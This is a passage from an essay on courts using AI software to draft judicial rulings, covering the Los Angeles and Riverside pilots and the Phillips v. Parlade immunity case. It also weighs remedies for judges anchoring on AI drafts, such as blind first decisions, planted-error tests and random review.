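Two California courts could have provided such a test. In February 2026 the Los Angeles court gave about half a dozen civil judges access to software from Learned Hand, which Shlomo Klapper, a former federal law clerk, founded in 2024. The judges upload the papers in a case and get back an organised record, a summary, legal research and analysis. The Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings* reports that the software can also draft a tentative ruling, a provisional decision that California judges often give the parties before a hearing, and can base the draft's style on samples of the judge's own writing. This may make it harder for a judge to remember which ideas in the draft were hers.

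The Los Angeles contract costs about $314,000 and runs into early 2027. Riverside County has a $10,000 agreement, and its staff attorneys mainly use the tool for research memos that help judges reach decisions, the news organisation CalMatters reported in May 2026. A Riverside judge might therefore receive the AI system's analysis in a memo under an attorney's name.

#### What judges check and litigants learn

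The Los Angeles court requires judges to review and edit a draft before they adopt it. The software helps by linking its statements to their sources and checking every sentence. This should catch mistakes like Wingate's. It is much less likely to catch omissions, because a draft that leaves out the shopkeeper's note contains no sentence about it to check.

Both courts' policies require disclosure only if AI wrote the entire document. A judge who changes a single sentence has met the duty to edit, and she then doesn't have to tell the parties she used AI, because it didn't write the whole ruling. State rules ask judges to consider disclosing their use of generative AI but don't require it.

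Both courts also refused to tell CalMatters whether the people whose cases were involved knew about the tests. A Los Angeles court spokesperson said the tests used only motions that judges had already decided. That seems to conflict with the earlier report that judges had started using the tool to draft rulings, and the contract allows testing on live cases.

If the tests use motions the judge has already decided, they are a sensible first step, because the court can compare each draft with a ruling she made without seeing it. But they can't measure how much a draft would have influenced her.

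#### The critics and the results

The main criticism of AI-drafted rulings is that they can anchor the judge. Nathan Hochman, the Los Angeles district attorney, told the Los Angeles Times that a clerk's tentative view already sways a judge who hasn't formed her own, and he considers AI-drafted rulings "problematic". A judge outside the pilot made the same point anonymously. Hochman was happy for AI to help with repetitive work, so his objection is to the judge seeing a draft before she has formed her own view.

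Critics also worry that the court might expand its use of the tool. The contract covers possible uses in criminal cases, including motions to suppress evidence and requests for relief after conviction. Two judges told CalMatters that court leaders had discussed using it for petitions under California's Racial Justice Act, which lets people challenge convictions or sentences tainted by racial bias. The court's chief executive and Klapper denied any such plan, though a spokesperson confirmed that the contract would permit it.

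Klapper's best argument is about delay. When he was a clerk, some cases sat on his desk for nearly a year because he never had five free hours to read the motions. For those litigants, the alternative to an imperfectly checked draft was no ruling. He also argues that a machine's bias is easier to test than a human's, which is true, but this only helps if somebody publishes the tests. The company had published no results by May, and none seem to have followed. Even good results on accuracy would not show how carefully judges read the drafts.

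### Phillips v. Parlade

T. Matthew Phillips sued Mari Parlade, a state judge in Nevada, alleging that she had relied "wholly" on AI to rule in his case, without any human thought. A federal court dismissed the lawsuit on 12 August 2026, and he can't bring it again.

Judges in the United States have absolute immunity from civil liability for their judicial acts, even malicious ones. Phillips argued that a ruling made entirely by AI isn't a judicial act, and that Parlade had acted without any jurisdiction by delegating it. The court replied that issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function and that the dispute arose from a case before her. It considered the kind of act she had performed, not how she had reached the result. It added that Phillips had cited no authority for his argument about jurisdiction.

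The court in *Phillips* never found that Parlade had used AI, and Berman (2026), in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge’s Decision Was “Wholly” Made*, points out that nothing in the decision supports the allegation. The court also didn't decide whether a ruling made wholly by AI would be valid, or whether it would violate the losing party's right to a fair procedure. Nor did it address whether immunity covers an official or company that runs an AI judge when no human judge has signed anything, a question that a mixed court would raise.

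Phillips could still have objected in a state appeal or a disciplinary complaint, as Eugene Volokh explains in Reason's *Judge's Allegedly "Relying Wholly" on AI in Order* (2026). But both routes work badly for someone who doesn't know the court used AI. Lawsuits for damages also won't expose careless judges if courts dismiss them before anyone examines what happened, so the court itself has to collect the evidence.

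### Remedies and what they cost

#### The human decides first

The most direct protection against anchoring is to hide the AI system's answer until the judge has recorded her own. In the driver's case, she would read the file, type "cancel the fine, because I believe the shopkeeper", and only then see the draft. The court would learn how often her own answer matched the draft and how often she changed her answer after seeing it.

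A judge who already reads the file properly loses little time by recording her own answer before she turns to the AI's draft. Suppose, with invented figures, that reading a file takes 30 minutes and writing a ruling takes 45, so a case takes 75 minutes without AI. A judge who reads the file and then spends ten minutes correcting a draft needs 40. Recording her own answer first adds perhaps five minutes, for a total of 45. The added time is large only for a judge who would otherwise sign after five minutes, because she can no longer skip the file, but she wasn't providing the human decision the court promised.

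People also anchor on their own first answers, so a judge who has committed to one may dismiss a draft that correctly points out something she missed. The appeals court took Wingate off his case partly because it expected him to have trouble setting aside his earlier view, according to the opinion quoted in National Law Review's *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL* (2026). A judge should be able to change her answer without justifying the change to anyone but the parties.

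A court that can't have judges decide every case before seeing the draft could do so in a random tenth of cases. Suppose a court handles 3,000 drafts a year and judges decide 300 of those cases before seeing the draft. If they reach the draft's result 72 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent when they see it first, the drafts are changing the result in about 22 per cent of cases, give or take five percentage points. Some of those changes may be improvements, but the court could no longer claim that the drafts only save time on typing.

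#### Reasons in the judge's own words

A court can also ask the judge to write a few sentences herself about the losing side's best argument and why it failed. A judge who hasn't opened the driver's file would struggle to explain why she disbelieved the shopkeeper. The rule should apply whether she follows the draft or rejects it, because if she had to explain only her disagreements, agreeing would be less work and she would have a reason to prefer it.

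At five minutes a case, 2,000 cases would take about 167 hours of judges' time. The bigger problem is that a chatbot can write those sentences too, so a judge determined to avoid the work still can. This remedy mainly helps conscientious judges who would otherwise drift into deferring to the AI.

#### Telling the parties

Litigants have the strongest motive to find mistakes, and Reason advises them to check any ruling they lose for invented citations. They could check much more if the court gave them the AI system's draft with the judge's changes marked. The driver would see at once that neither version mentions the shopkeeper's note. The appeals and complaints that *Phillips* left open would also be more useful with this disclosure.

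It would lead losing parties to appeal more often, sometimes only because a machine was involved, and some judges would make cosmetic changes to look diligent. An unchanged draft isn't proof of neglect, since a careful judge may agree with every word. Disclosing the draft before the ruling, as Schwartz proposes for disputes over documents, avoids some of these problems because the parties can correct a mistake before it becomes a decision. But disclosure helps people with lawyers most, and panellists at the Stanford conference said three-quarters of litigants don't have one.

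#### Planted errors

To measure c, the share of errors a judge catches, a court can give her some drafts that it knows are wrong, such as one that overlooks a witness or applies a repealed rule. Airport security does something similar when software adds images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary luggage. Because the court knows every error it planted, it can calculate c directly, which it can't do from an override rate.

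The test files should be invented, or copied from closed cases with the details changed, so that no real litigant receives a deliberately wrong ruling. The planted mistakes also have to resemble the system's real ones, because if they are too obvious, every judge will pass.

A small test gives only a rough estimate of how well one judge catches errors. A judge who catches 16 errors out of 20 scores 80 per cent, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 94 per cent. If ten judges together catch 160 out of 200, the range for the group narrows to about 74 to 85 per cent. The scores are therefore better for deciding whether the court's procedure works than for ranking judges. Publishing only the group's score would also protect judicial independence, because a minister who disliked a judge's rulings couldn't use a poor score against her.

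Testing judges with planted errors takes time they could spend on real cases. Twenty 40-minute tests a year take each judge about 13 hours. That is reasonable in a court that can take away someone's home, but probably too much in one that handles only parking fines. The parking court could test a few judges at a time instead.

#### Random review of unchallenged decisions

A court also needs to check cases where nobody complained. Another judge should decide a random sample of them from the original file, without seeing the draft or the first ruling, because either could sway her. The court would then compare her rulings with the original ones.

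The sample doesn't have to be enormous. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n random decisions is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a court reviews n decisions and finds no errors, it can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. For 300 decisions, that limit is about 1 per cent. One error would raise it to about 1.6 per cent, and three errors to about 2.6 per cent. At 45 minutes a file, 300 reviews would take one judge 225 hours, or about six weeks.

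Even an error rate of 1 per cent means 1,000 wrong decisions a year in a court with 100,000 unchallenged decisions. The rule assumes that the reviewer notices every error. If the reviewer catches only half, finding none in 300 shows only that the rate is below about 2 per cent. One judge may also be careless even when the result for the whole court is good. If only 20 of the 300 decisions were that judge's, and the reviewer found no errors among them, the judge's error rate could still be as high as 14 per cent.

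The court also has to decide what counts as an error. Two careful judges may disagree about whether eighteen minutes in a shop qualifies as loading without either being wrong. A third judge could review each disagreement and count only clear mistakes, such as evidence that the first judge ignored or a rule she misread.

Random review can't replace the other remedies, because it checks whether decisions are right, not who made them. If an AI system were wrong in only one case in a thousand, a judge who signed everything unread would easily pass. Huq would probably not mind, since he thinks people are owed better decisions, not human ones. But a driver who asked for a human wouldn't have got one, and the judge couldn't answer for a finding she never made. A court that promises human decisions therefore also needs planted errors or blind first decisions.

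When a review finds a clear mistake, the court should tell the person it harmed and reopen the case. This makes some decisions less final, and a landlord or a city may reasonably want to know when a case is over. A one-year time limit would address most of that concern. For a fine, the court could simply refund the money.
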